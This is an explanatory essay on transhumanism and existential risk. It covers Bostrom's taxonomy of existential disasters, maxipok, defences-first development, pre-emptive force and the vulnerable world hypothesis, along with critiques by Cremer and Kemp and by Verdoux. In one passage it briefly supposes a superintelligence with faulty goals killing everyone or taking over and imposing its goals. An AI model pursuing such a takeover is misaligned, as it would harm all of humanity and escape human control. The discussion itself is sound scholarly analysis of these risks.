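# Existential risk from advanced technology and the transhumanist fear that intelligent life will die out

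## What transhumanists hope for and what they fear

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits of lifespan, intellect and well-being. A transhumanist community formed in the late 1980s and the 1990s, greatly helped by the internet. Its members have hoped for greater intelligence and an end to ageing and involuntary suffering. Since their first joint declaration, they have also feared that these technologies could end intelligent life through accident, deliberate misuse or war. Philosophers call this danger existential risk, a term that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and a founder of the World Transhumanist Association, defined in 2002.

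Transhumanists' hopes and fears largely concern the same technologies. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, Beard and Torres (2024) point out that the technologies transhumanists need tend to be "dual use", meaning that they serve both helpful and destructive ends. Gene editing, for example, might one day halt or reverse ageing, but it might also let a malicious person make a pathogen worse than any in nature. Transhumanists who want to use it to extend life therefore also have to consider how to deal with the risk of such a pathogen.

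### Enhancement and the posthuman

*The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) defines transhumanism partly as a movement of people who think it is possible and desirable to fundamentally improve the human condition "through applied reason", especially through technologies that end ageing and greatly increase human capacities. It also defines transhumanism as the study of the potential benefits and dangers of those technologies.

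An enhancement is a change to body or mind that raises a capacity above normal, whereas therapy cures or relieves a disease. A drug that restores memory in a patient with dementia is therapy, but the same drug is an enhancement when a healthy student takes it to remember more. Life extension does not fit neatly into either category. Medicine already lengthens lives by curing diseases one at a time, but according to the FAQ, a serious gain in healthy years would require doctors to slow ageing itself or replace worn-out cells and tissues, perhaps with gene therapy and stem cells. Bostrom (1998) admitted in *What Is Transhumanism?* that no treatment then available did better than controlled caloric restriction.

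Cognitive enhancement covers drugs for memory and concentration, as well as more speculative devices that would connect the brain to a computer. Uploading would go much further. A machine would scan the connections between a brain's cells in full detail, and a computer would then simulate the brain. If certain philosophical assumptions about consciousness and personal identity hold, the person would go on living in the simulation, could keep back-up copies in case of accidents and could think faster on faster hardware. Bostrom expected that uploading would need mature molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical form of manufacturing that places atoms precisely. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed its central device, the assembler, in the 1980s. This molecular construction machine would use tiny computer-controlled arms to build almost any chemically stable structure, including another assembler.

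In the 1998 essay, Bostrom hypothesized that several such changes, or others equally profound, will become feasible within about seventy years, and he called this the "Technology Postulate." He presented it as a falsifiable claim that needs scientific argument. Most of what transhumanists hope for and fear depends on something like it.

A posthuman is a possible future being whose basic capacities far exceed those of any present human. In the FAQ, Bostrom warned against reading the word as "whatever comes after humans", since humans and posthumans might exist at the same time. He wrote that a posthuman might be a wholly artificial intelligence, an enhanced upload, or a biological human after many smaller changes that add up. He thought an indefinitely long, healthy and active life would probably be enough to make someone posthuman, provided the person went on gathering memories, skills and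 intelligence. The FAQ's ideal is a world in which people may choose enhancement or decline it.

### The fear in the founding documents

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, as Bostrom recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Its two founding documents were a declaration and the first version of the FAQ. On 27 March 1998 Bostrom e-mailed round a draft of the declaration, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*. Its fifth clause warned that humanity might lose the benefits of technology through technophobia and needless bans, or lose everything in a disaster or war. T0Morrow (1998) replied two days later that the phrase "on the other hand" made this clause reasonable in tone but more like a policy than a principle, and suggested "Transhumanist Declaration" among other titles. Bostrom's announcement of the *Transhumanist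 Declaration* (1998) shows that the text had that name by 8 April.

The early Declaration survives in an appendix to the original journal text of Bostrom's history, but later reprints carry the 2009 version instead. Clause 5 says it would be "tragic" if people lost the potential benefits of technology through "technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", and that it would "also be tragic if intelligent life went extinct" through a disaster or war involving advanced technology. The Declaration does not say which would be worse, but clause 3 expresses the belief that people have a better chance of turning new technology to their advantage if they are open and welcoming to it than if they ban it.

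In March 2009, after several rounds of revision, the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation, adopted the current text of *The Transhumanist Declaration* of Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998). Clause 3 now begins: "We recognize that humanity faces serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies." It then describes realistic scenarios, some drastic and some subtle, in which people lose most or all of what they value, and ends by noting that "not all change is progress". Clause 5 lists the "reduction of existential risks" among the "urgent priorities" that should be "heavily funded". The text no longer includes the complaint about technophobia or the sentence against bans.

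That is a real but limited shift of emphasis. Clause 5 of the 2009 Declaration lists reducing existential risks alongside preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving human foresight and wisdom, without ranking them. People could sign it whether they think survival must come first or that curing ageing cannot wait.

Transhumanists themselves raised this fear alongside their hopes. In his 1998 essay, Bostrom listed ten prospects that the new technologies might open. The seventh, just after vastly extended life spans, is "Extinction of intelligent life", and his example was a terrorist group that obtains nanotechnology before anyone has built a defence. In a 2001 postscript, he wrote that his attention had moved towards obstacles and downsides. His paper on existential risks appeared a few months later.

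### What counts as an existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) first measured risks by their scope (the size of the group in danger), intensity (how badly each member would fare), and probability (the best current estimate of how likely the bad outcome is). He then drew a grid of scope and intensity, with an example in every cell except the last, which he marked with an X.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
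|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X: existential risk, for example the release of self-copying machines that consume the biosphere |

People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it. A terminal harm destroys its victims or cripples them for good, so a life sentence in prison is terminal for the prisoner. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A global catastrophe does great harm worldwide, but humanity can recover from it. Bostrom's examples are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years.

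Probability in this scheme depends on what people know. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that its explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk because there was some subjective probability of disaster at the time. A list of existential risks can therefore grow or shrink as science advances, even if the actual danger hasn't changed.

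Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes, with names that echo T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends.

In a *bang*, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. Bostrom's leading example is the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in which someone builds and releases bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. He judged such a robot considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so there would probably be a dangerous period when the robots could be built but the defence was not ready. Controlling the technology during that period would be hard, because building the robots requires no rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could find.

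In a *crunch*, human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. For example, a war could destroy industrial civilisation but leave survivors. They might never redevelop advanced technology, because the easily reached coal, oil and ores their ancestors relied on are now largely gone.

In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. For example, one person's upload might improve its own mind, use the improved mind to design further improvements, and soon become far more intelligent than everyone else. If it then stopped anyone else from uploading, the posthuman world would reflect the preferences of a single egoist.

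In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then slowly and irreversibly loses the things people value. In Bostrom's main scenario, evolution causes this loss. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection would work far faster among them than among humans. Those that spent everything on growth would outcompete those that spent some of their resources on play or anything else that gave no competitive advantage. Only a highest authority able to tax the pure competitors everywhere could protect the rest. Without one, the eventual winners might not even be conscious. Bostrom presented this scenario as a suggestive story and did not claim to have proved it.

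The classes describe outcomes, and one cause can lead to several of them. Bostrom lists superintelligence (an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field) under two classes. A superintelligence with faulty goals might kill everyone, which would be a bang, or it might take over and impose those goals on a posthuman world, which would be a shriek.

Two features of the definition matter for nearly every later dispute. The first is that it covers "Earth-originating intelligent life", a wider category than *Homo sapiens*. The death of every human would be extinction in the ordinary sense, but it would end intelligent life only if no successor, meaning a posthuman or artificial mind, carried it on. The definition cannot settle the moral question of whether such a successor would make the loss of humanity acceptable.

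The definition also treats a failure to become posthuman as a disaster. Bostrom included "technological arrest" among the crunches, in which the transition to posthumanity proves too difficult. On his terms, a peaceful world that fed and educated all its people for a million years but never exceeded present human capacities would have suffered an existential disaster, and would belong in the same cell of the grid as a world that killed itself with nuclear weapons. Bostrom concluded that without technology, humanity's chances of avoiding existential disaster would be nil. But that conclusion follows from the definition and is not evidence that people with modest technology would soon die out. Someone who dreads annihilation and cares little about becoming posthuman can accept the first half of the definition and reject the second. That person would judge technology by whether it prevents deaths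 or improves lives, and would find it much harder to set aside Bostrom's own judgement that the gravest risks come from advanced technology.

Bostrom acknowledged that values enter elsewhere too. Deciding which futures are shrieks requires first deciding which futures are desirable. If a desirable future must include the people alive today, then even a smooth transition that came eighty years late would count as a major existential risk, unless life extension or freezing the dead had preserved most of them for it. This reading comes close to a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. He left the matter unresolved.

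### From the atomic bomb to a field of research

The idea that humans could die out by natural processes is fairly recent. Beard and Torres trace it to the nineteenth century, after the zoologist Georges Cuvier had shown that species go extinct and Charles Darwin had placed humans among the animals. Scientists still had no agreed means by which everyone might die soon, and nuclear weapons later became a candidate.

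On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented to reporters in London a warning that Albert Einstein had backed in one of his last public acts. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) the signatories described themselves as members of a species "whose continued existence is in doubt". They feared that radioactive particles from hydrogen bombs would spread around the world and kill slowly. They asked the public to choose, in a sentence quoted in the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"*: "Shall we put an end to the human race; or shall mankind renounce war?" According to Pugwash's account of the London launch, eleven eminent scientists eventually signed the manifesto, and it led to a conference of scientists at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957.

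None of this concerned posthumans, and neither did the warnings of scientists in the 1980s about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests across the world. These earlier writers mostly considered one threat at a time and counted the loss in human lives. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie brought many threats together in *The End of the World*, a book on the science and ethics of human extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees did something similar for general readers in *Our Final Century* (2003).

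Beard and Torres nevertheless date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which came between the two books. They credit it with treating all the threats as one problem and with moving attention from the deaths to the future those deaths would prevent. In their account, the field began with transhumanists because people who expected an enormous and splendid posthuman future had an unusually strong reason to worry about anything that might prevent it. As these people studied the technologies that would bring that future about, they also noticed how dangerous the technologies were. Russell and Rees show that people can fear extinction without holding transhumanist beliefs. Transhumanists contributed the second half of the definition, which concerns lost potential.

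Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, and the institute closed in 2024. By then the field had spread well beyond its founders. Beard and Torres describe a second wave of work after 2009, which grew with the effective altruism movement and drew on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now. A third wave came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers study how global systems fail and take less interest in ethics. Beard and Torres add that many scholars have moved between the waves without noticing much change in their views, so the divisions are best treated as approximate.

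### Three views of how the hope and the fear fit together

The view closest to the founding documents is that enhancement is worth having and that only a surviving civilisation can have it. Its defenders therefore give great weight to avoiding existential disaster, a priority that Bostrom summarised in a rule of thumb called maxipok. They favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defences arrive first, an approach called differential technological development, but they do not want to stop technology as a whole.

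Others favour pressing ahead because they regard present human capacities as part of the danger. They argue that people of ordinary intelligence and foresight already hold weapons they may be unable to manage. They think more capable minds might manage these weapons better, so a long delay would leave humanity exposed for longer.

Advocates of relinquishment want people to stop researching or using technologies they judge too dangerous, while those who hold milder versions of the position want only a slower pace. The computer scientist Bill Joy made the best-known case for relinquishment in his 2000 magazine article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Beard and Torres quote his proposal "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He named genetics, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, on which most transhumanist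 hopes depend.

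## The founding view: enhancement requires that intelligent life survive

Humanity cannot become posthuman if it dies out, so the founders of organised transhumanism made survival part of their programme. Bostrom made the fullest case for this view in his 2002 paper on existential risks and in the Transhumanist FAQ. The Transhumanist Declaration, which Anders Sandberg co-wrote, takes a looser view, including survival among its aims without ranking it above the rest.

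1. A posthuman future could be very good.
2. People can reach it only through technology.
3. The gravest risks to intelligent life now come from technology as well.
4. People normally learn to handle a danger by trial and error, and that method fails when one error is final.
5. Reducing existential risk therefore comes first, and technological development should continue under guidance.

In the FAQ, Bostrom describes transhumanists who want minds as far above any human genius as humans are above other primates, along with freedom from ageing and a greater capacity for love, pleasure and art. He concedes that present humans can hardly imagine such a life, but the argument requires only that a posthuman future *could* be very good. Bostrom also counts posthuman futures that turn out badly, which he calls "shrieks" and "whimpers", among the disasters to avoid.

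Few dispute that enhancement depends on technology. Education and culture improve people within the limits of the human brain. Natural selection might change the brain itself, but that would take a great many generations, each lasting at least fifteen years or so.

The claim about the gravest risks rests more on judgement. Bostrom ranked the dangers in each of his four classes by rough probability, and the top one in every class came from human activity. He reasoned that natural hazards had failed to wipe out humans in hundreds of thousands of years, so they were unlikely to do so in the next century or two. Nobody has a comparable record for technologies that do not exist yet. He also warned that only survivors can look back on a record of survival, so a species that had merely been lucky would see the same record.

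The point about trial and error doesn't depend on a forecast. Governments and engineers learned from car accidents, epidemics and the Chernobyl reactor explosion because survivors could study what had gone wrong, but nobody could do that after extinction. This also makes precaution difficult, since people have no earlier cases to learn from about which precautions work.

Some readers will think the natural conclusion is to stop. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the institute's researchers gave five reasons for not stopping technological progress:

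- Some technologies reduce the risks that nature or other technologies create.
- A permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe.
- People sometimes have reasons to act that have nothing to do with existential risk.
- An attempt to halt progress would probably fail, and the resulting conflict or one-sided restraint could leave the world in more danger.
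- Cheaper ways of reducing the risk exist.

They allowed exceptions for particular technologies, such as biological weapons.

### What "nil" proves

The idea that a permanent failure to develop technology would be a catastrophe goes back to the 2002 paper, where Bostrom put the chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology at "nil". This estimate follows from his definition of existential disaster, which includes never becoming posthuman, and doesn't depend on any facts about asteroids, volcanoes or disease.

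If the definition covered only extinction, the answer would depend on how long people without advanced technology could survive natural hazards. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2024) cites a best guess of between zero and 0.05 per cent for the chance that such hazards kill everyone in a given century. If the risk stayed at the top of that range, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 140,000 years, and less than a one per cent chance of lasting a million. So there is a serious argument that natural hazards would eventually destroy a species that cannot defend itself. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in *The Precipice* (2020), claiming that giving up further technological development would ensure destruction by natural risks. Cremer and Kemp reply that they have seen no convincing analysis of why present technology and better-directed resources could not protect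 people. They also see no reason why a society that wants defences against asteroids must develop every dangerous invention too.

The empirical version of the argument works on a very long timescale. At 0.05 per cent per century, a pause of two hundred years would expose humanity to a natural extinction risk of about one in a thousand. The definition does not rule out such a pause either, because it covers only permanent failure. People who died during the pause would have a separate objection, which belongs to the debate about delaying technology. Bostrom's "nil" is therefore an argument against giving up technology for ever, but not a reason to develop it quickly.

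### Why markets supply too little safety

Even if everyone accepted that survival comes first, ordinary incentives would not produce enough effort. Protection against extinction is a global public good, meaning that one person's benefit leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who refuse to pay. In the FAQ, Bostrom points out that everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, which tempts each person to leave the effort to others.

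Suppose a safety programme costs 30 billion dollars and is worth 100 billion to the people now alive, spread evenly among them. Even the most populous country has less than a fifth of the world's people, so it would gain less than 20 billion dollars and would lose by paying for the programme alone. If every government reasons this way, nobody builds the programme, even though it is worth more than it costs.

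The real shortfall is larger, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born. Bostrom describes all future generations as sharing a stake in the outcome, but they cannot buy safety, vote for it or sue anyone who neglects it. Courts could not make a company pay for causing extinction, as they might for poisoning a river, because nobody would be left to bring the case. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since a winner could never collect. Insurance against it would be worthless for the same reason.

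If most countries banned a destructive form of nanotechnology but a few went ahead with it, the bans might protect no one. The majority could offer to pay the others to join a treaty, but any country whose signature was essential could hold out for more money, and the deal might collapse even though it would leave everyone better off. Bostrom therefore wanted an international framework that shares the costs fairly, but if that proved impossible, he would accept any arrangement that provided roughly the right amount of safety.

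### Defences first

Bostrom's main practical proposal is differential technological development, which means trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. He reasoned that a technology with large commercial value will probably be developed somewhere, and that no ban on it can be fully enforced. A ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer still prevents most of the damage if a few factories cheat, but a single group that broke a ban on self-copying robots could end life on Earth.

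In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) later gave this outlook a more general basis, the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If they neglect one route to a capability, general advances will make another easy. Bostrom admitted that the conjecture could be false, since some possible technologies might stay out of reach however long people tried. If it is true, people cannot choose which capabilities they eventually get, but they can still influence the order in which those capabilities arrive.

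Nanotechnology shows why the order in which technologies are developed matters. Bostrom expected destructive self-copying robots to be easier to build than a defence against them, so he feared a window of vulnerability between the two. The longer the window lasts, the more chances terrorists or reckless governments have to use the weapon, and two rival powers that had it might each feel pressure to strike first. People can shorten the window by working harder on the defence or delaying the weapon, and can reduce the risk in the meantime by keeping the weapon from spreading. Ideally, the defence would be ready before the weapon.

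In biology, Bostrom wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them as long as possible. He considered advances neutral for security if they helped attack and defence equally, unless "countries we identify as responsible" made them and so gained an advantage over potential enemies. This exception is a weak point, because every country is likely to consider itself responsible, and letting responsible countries move faster could then feed the arms races that Bostrom feared.

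Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone could reliably tell, years or decades ahead, which of several technologies that do not yet exist will prove riskier. And they question why speeding and slowing many interlinked technologies across the world should be easier than banning a few. Both are strong objections to any detailed schedule for the whole of science. They are weaker in clear cases, because no one needs a long-term forecast to see that a vaccine is more protective than the virus it works against.

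### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom applied the same method to the two technologies that worried him most and concluded that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up research, which would shorten the time between the first dangerous robots and an adequate defence. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Superintelligence had its own dangers, but he thought people would have to face them eventually whatever they did. His main exception was that nanotechnology might have to come first if it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

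A little arithmetic shows what the argument assumes. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence brings disaster. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology does so when people face it unaided, and let *m* be the smaller chance when a superintelligence helps them. The chance of surviving both technologies is then

- (1 − *s*) × (1 − *m*) if superintelligence comes first, and
- (1 − *n*) × (1 − *s*) if nanotechnology comes first.

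The factor (1 − *s*) appears in both products, so superintelligence should come first whenever *m* is smaller than *n*. With made-up values of 10 per cent for *s*, 20 per cent for *n* and 2 per cent for *m*, the chance of survival is 88 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 72 per cent if nanotechnology does. Raising *s* lowers both chances without changing which is higher. The argument therefore isn't weakened by the fact that many people now fear artificial intelligence more than nanotechnology.

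The argument fails if *s* depends on timing. Suppose that rushing to superintelligence raises its risk to 30 per cent, because nobody has yet learned to give it safe goals, whereas waiting would keep the risk at 10 per cent. Developing superintelligence first then gives a 69 per cent chance of survival, compared with 72 per cent for developing nanotechnology first. Bostrom remarks that people must face the danger at some point, but they could still reduce it by preparing for longer.

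The 2002 argument also looks weaker today because it supports hurrying only if advanced nanotechnology might otherwise arrive before superintelligence. That seemed a real possibility at the time, but no laboratory is known to have built a general assembler since then, while artificial intelligence has advanced quickly. Superintelligence now seems likely to arrive first, as Bostrom wanted, without anyone hurrying. People could delay it for years and still have it before nanotechnology, so his comparison of the two no longer supports haste. A case for haste would need a different danger, such as engineered disease, and evidence that superintelligence would reduce that danger by more than the risk added by rushing.

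### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom summed up his priorities in a rule he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, and accepted that they have other moral aims too.

Maxipok's name resembles maximin, an older rule for choosing the action with the best worst case, but the two rules lead to very different advice. Suppose a government can fund either safety research, which gives a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, or a permanent festival, which gives an 80 per cent chance. The worst case under both policies is extinction, because some dangers cannot be removed. Bostrom's example is a change in the vacuum of space that starts in a distant galaxy and destroys everything it reaches. Maximin compares only the worst cases, so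 it favours the festival, which people would enjoy more than the research before they died. Bostrom observed that the rule would have everyone "partying as if there were no tomorrow". Maxipok favours the research because it gives a higher chance of avoiding disaster.

Maxipok also ignores differences between okay outcomes. It favours a 90 per cent chance of a decent future over an 89 per cent chance of a magnificent one. In the FAQ, Bostrom defends this by saying that the possible benefits of technology are so abundant that getting them at all matters more than getting them in the best form. The definition of an okay outcome also limits the problem, since a future that realised only a sliver of what was possible would be a shriek and would not count as okay. *Beyond Existential Risk (2026)* rejects maxipok on the ground that people can improve the long-term future in other ways.

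### Pre-emptive force

A rule that puts survival first raises the question of what actions it would justify. Bostrom considered a hard case in which a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler. Experts can see that destructive self-copying robots will be far easier to make than a defence against them, and designs for the robots may already be on the internet. Most of the underlying research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom argued that a hostile state, a hate group or a lone psychopath would sooner or later release such a robot.

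Bostrom's remedy in this case was strict but temporary regulation, with thorough monitoring, until defences were ready. He hoped most countries would join the coalition willingly, and it would first try to persuade the rest. If persuasion failed, it would have to use force or threaten it. He held that preventing the destruction of humankind would override the usual prohibition on violating a nation's sovereignty. He considered it an act of aggression for a country to press on without adequate regulation, even if it had attacked nobody. The intervention should go no further than necessary, and the coalition might owe compensation to citizens who bore little responsibility for their leaders' choice.

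Bostrom's conclusion is hard to resist if every detail of the story is true, but a real government would never know that. He insists that nobody can wait for a demonstration of the danger, since the demonstration might be the end of everything. A coalition would therefore have to go to war based on a prediction about a weapon that nobody had used. The coalition could be wrong, and so could a rival that made the opposite prediction. A war between major powers might also start the catastrophe that the coalition meant to prevent.

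Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute later stated the general priority more cautiously. They wrote that, on certain widely held moral assumptions, reducing existential risk is a dominant priority when people pursue it by "deontologically permissible methods", meaning those that break no moral duty. This leaves open whether a pre-emptive attack could ever be permissible.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

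In 2019 Bostrom generalised the nanotechnology story into the vulnerable world hypothesis. *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, a version of the argument published in the magazine Aeon, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have done more good than harm. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, dangerous but survivable, because they turned out to be hard to make. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. To show how close the world may have come, the essay describes a hypothetical world in which a nuclear explosion required only glass, metal and an electric current. Governments could not have kept those materials from everyone, and if civilisation had collapsed and recovered, someone would have rediscovered the method.

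A summary posted online as *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* reproduces the hypothesis's formal statement. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly that of today's world, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably settle global disputes, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would welcome mass destruction. The devastation of civilisation need not mean extinction, so the hypothesis covers more than existential risk.

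Cremer and Kemp list the four kinds of danger that Bostrom distinguished:

- **Easy nukes** are weapons of mass destruction that are simple to obtain and use.
- **A safe first strike** is an attack that lets one power destroy others without suffering for it.
- **Surprising strangelets** are experiments that carry a hidden or underestimated chance of catastrophe. The name comes from a hypothetical form of nuclear matter.
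- **Accumulated damage** comes from individuals who each do a little harm and together cause a disaster.

Bostrom's remedy combines much stronger global governance with policing that stops crimes before they happen. In the most extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. Officials watch the recordings and can send police or drones to stop a suspect, while artificial intelligence monitors the officials for abuse. As with the pre-emptive strike, the difficulty is timing, because in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be running before anyone invented the dangerous technology.

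The urn illustrates how luck may explain part of humanity's survival so far, but it leaves out how one invention can change the danger of another. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* revises the model to include this, since some technologies are antidotes to others. In the revised model, a society that discovered every possible technology at once would be safe, and only certain sequences of discovery are dangerous. This fits well with Bostrom's advice to develop defences first. However, the essay also assumes that nobody knows how risky a technology will be before inventing it, in which case choosing a safe sequence would be largely guesswork.

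The proposed remedy, worldwide surveillance, is more doubtful than the hypothesis. The same essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, calls Bostrom's argument a "wet blanket" on political liberty, because liberty encourages invention and so becomes dangerous when invention is. Cremer and Kemp see little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and note that the governments, military industries and technology companies that create many of the worst hazards would often be the ones running the surveillance. Bostrom's earlier paper listed a stable, repressive world government among the existential disasters, and a worldwide surveillance system would give such a government the means to last. By his own rule, people should build the system only if it prevents more disaster than it makes possible, and nobody has a reliable estimate of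 either.

### Does the definition assume the goal?

Cremer and Kemp's broadest objection is to how the field defines existential risk. They argue that the field has relied on a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total well-being, including by adding happy people. Bostrom later made the goal more explicit by defining existential risk in terms of "technological maturity", a state close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Like the 2002 definition, this one equates a lasting, fair society without advanced technology with extinction, which Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find strange.

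Cremer and Kemp also doubt that a small group should define disaster for everyone. In the most recent good survey they found, from 2007, 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association responded; 90 per cent were male, and the median age was in the early thirties. If the definition of catastrophe includes stopping technology, researchers have a reason to dismiss bans before studying whether they would work, and dangerous development begins to look compulsory. Cremer and Kemp want scholars to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethical question of which futures are worth having.

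Part of this objection is easy to answer. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view can still be correct. They also grant that Bostrom's open statement of his values has an advantage over vaguer definitions, because readers can see what they are rejecting. And a field that studied only extinction would leave out permanent global tyranny, which most people would want it to help prevent.

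The better reply is to drop the disputed half of the definition and use "existential disaster" to mean only the end of intelligent life. Technology could still be the gravest source of that danger. Trial and error would still fail against it, markets would supply too little protection, and it would make sense to develop defences before weapons. Someone with no wish to become posthuman could accept all of these claims from the founding argument.

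Without the claim that abandoning technology would itself be a catastrophe, the case for continued development has to rest on the institute's four other reasons. These depend largely on facts about the world, especially whether an attempt to stop a dangerous technology would fail or backfire. Cremer and Kemp offer a counterexample to the view that such attempts fail. During the Vietnam War the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against the hostile use of such methods seems to have curtailed further research. This is evidence that states can give up a weapon they have already used. It is weaker evidence about self-copying robots, because the world would survive a government secretly making rain but might not survive one secretly building such robots.

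## The case for pressing ahead with new technology

Bostrom accepts continued technological development provided that defences arrive before weapons. Other writers agree that new technology is dangerous but want development to continue or speed up anyway. Some think every alternative is even more dangerous, while others think that people who hold a technology back overlook the benefits they lose. A writer can hold either view without the other. For example, someone who thinks bans would backfire may still expect little good from technology.

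### Rational capitulationism

The bleakest argument for pressing ahead comes from Philippe Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*. Verdoux rejected the common transhumanist view of history as a record of progress, expected the future to be grim, and still concluded that people should pursue enhancement. Verdoux named this position "rational capitulationism". It has two premises and a conclusion:

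1. The transhumanist programme would raise the chance that humanity destroys itself.
2. The alternatives would almost certainly raise that chance more.
3. So anyone who wants to keep the increase as small as possible should choose the transhumanist programme.

Verdoux supported the first premise by counting risks. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed 23 categories of existential risk, most of them technological, whereas before 1945 there were only one or two, such as the impact of a large asteroid. Verdoux concluded that a century of technology, from 1945 to 2045, would multiply the number of categories by 12 to 23, and that the probability of disaster had probably risen too. The count is weak evidence, because four of the 23 categories are catch-alls for "something unforeseen", and splitting any category in two would raise the total without increasing the danger.

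Verdoux also suggested that the gravest risks might grow exponentially, because they come from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and transhumanists expect those fields to advance exponentially. But doubling a technology's power need not double the chance that it kills everyone. Still, the first premise requires only that powerful new technologies add some danger that people would not otherwise face, which most transhumanists already accept.

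Verdoux's more useful point is that defences against dangerous technologies can at best restore an earlier level of security. If engineers invented self-copying robots that could consume the biosphere, and then built police robots to stop them, people would be about as safe as before either invention, but their safety would now depend on an expensive and complicated system. Defences against natural hazards such as asteroids, by contrast, would make people safer than they have ever been.

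### Are the alternatives worse?

Verdoux's conclusion depends on the claim that every alternative is more dangerous, and the paper considers three.

Under *broad relinquishment*, people would give up whole fields, such as genetic engineering or nanotechnology. Verdoux relied on the philosopher Mark Walker, who argued that complete safety from genetic engineering would require destroying all its tools and everything people know about it. Walker compared this with the prohibition of alcohol in the United States, which failed partly because so many people knew how to brew and had the equipment. He added that few countries would give up genetic engineering without good assurance that all the others would too. Verdoux concluded that a moratorium would drive the work underground, to amateurs more dangerous than professionals in controlled laboratories.

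The *steady-as-she-goes* policy would let people keep using technology to transform the world but ban them from using it to transform human beings. Verdoux attributes it to the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who holds that equal rights rest on a nature all humans share. Verdoux argues that this ban would also send experimenters underground, and that Fukuyama has no plan for controlling the dangerous technologies he would still allow.

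*Anarcho-primitivists* want to return to hunting and gathering. Verdoux took their view of the past seriously, citing anthropological evidence that human health declined after farming began and, for most people, stayed worse until the twentieth century. But hunting and gathering could not feed the present population, and Verdoux found the suffering a return would cause morally repugnant.

That is a good reason to reject primitivism, but it doesn't support the second premise, which concerns the chance of self-annihilation. Verdoux gives no reason to think that scattered bands of hunters would be more likely to destroy themselves than posthumans with nanotechnology. At most, the argument shows that transhumanism is the safest of the morally acceptable options.

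The claim about underground research depends on figures that nobody has. A ban would change how many people do the work as well as how careful they are. Suppose 10,000 professional researchers each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which makes a combined risk of about 1 per cent. If a ban left only 100 amateurs, each ten times as dangerous as a professional, the risk would fall to about 0.1 per cent. The amateurs would have to be a hundred times as dangerous as professionals for the ban to make no difference to the risk. They would also have to work without the journals, suppliers and trained colleagues that a legal field provides.

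These numbers are invented, but they show what researchers would need to find out: how many people continue the work after a ban, how far they get on their own, and whether earlier bans shifted dangerous work to less careful people. Walker's point about disarmament is harder to answer than the one about amateurs, because a government that cheated could keep its professional laboratories running in secret.

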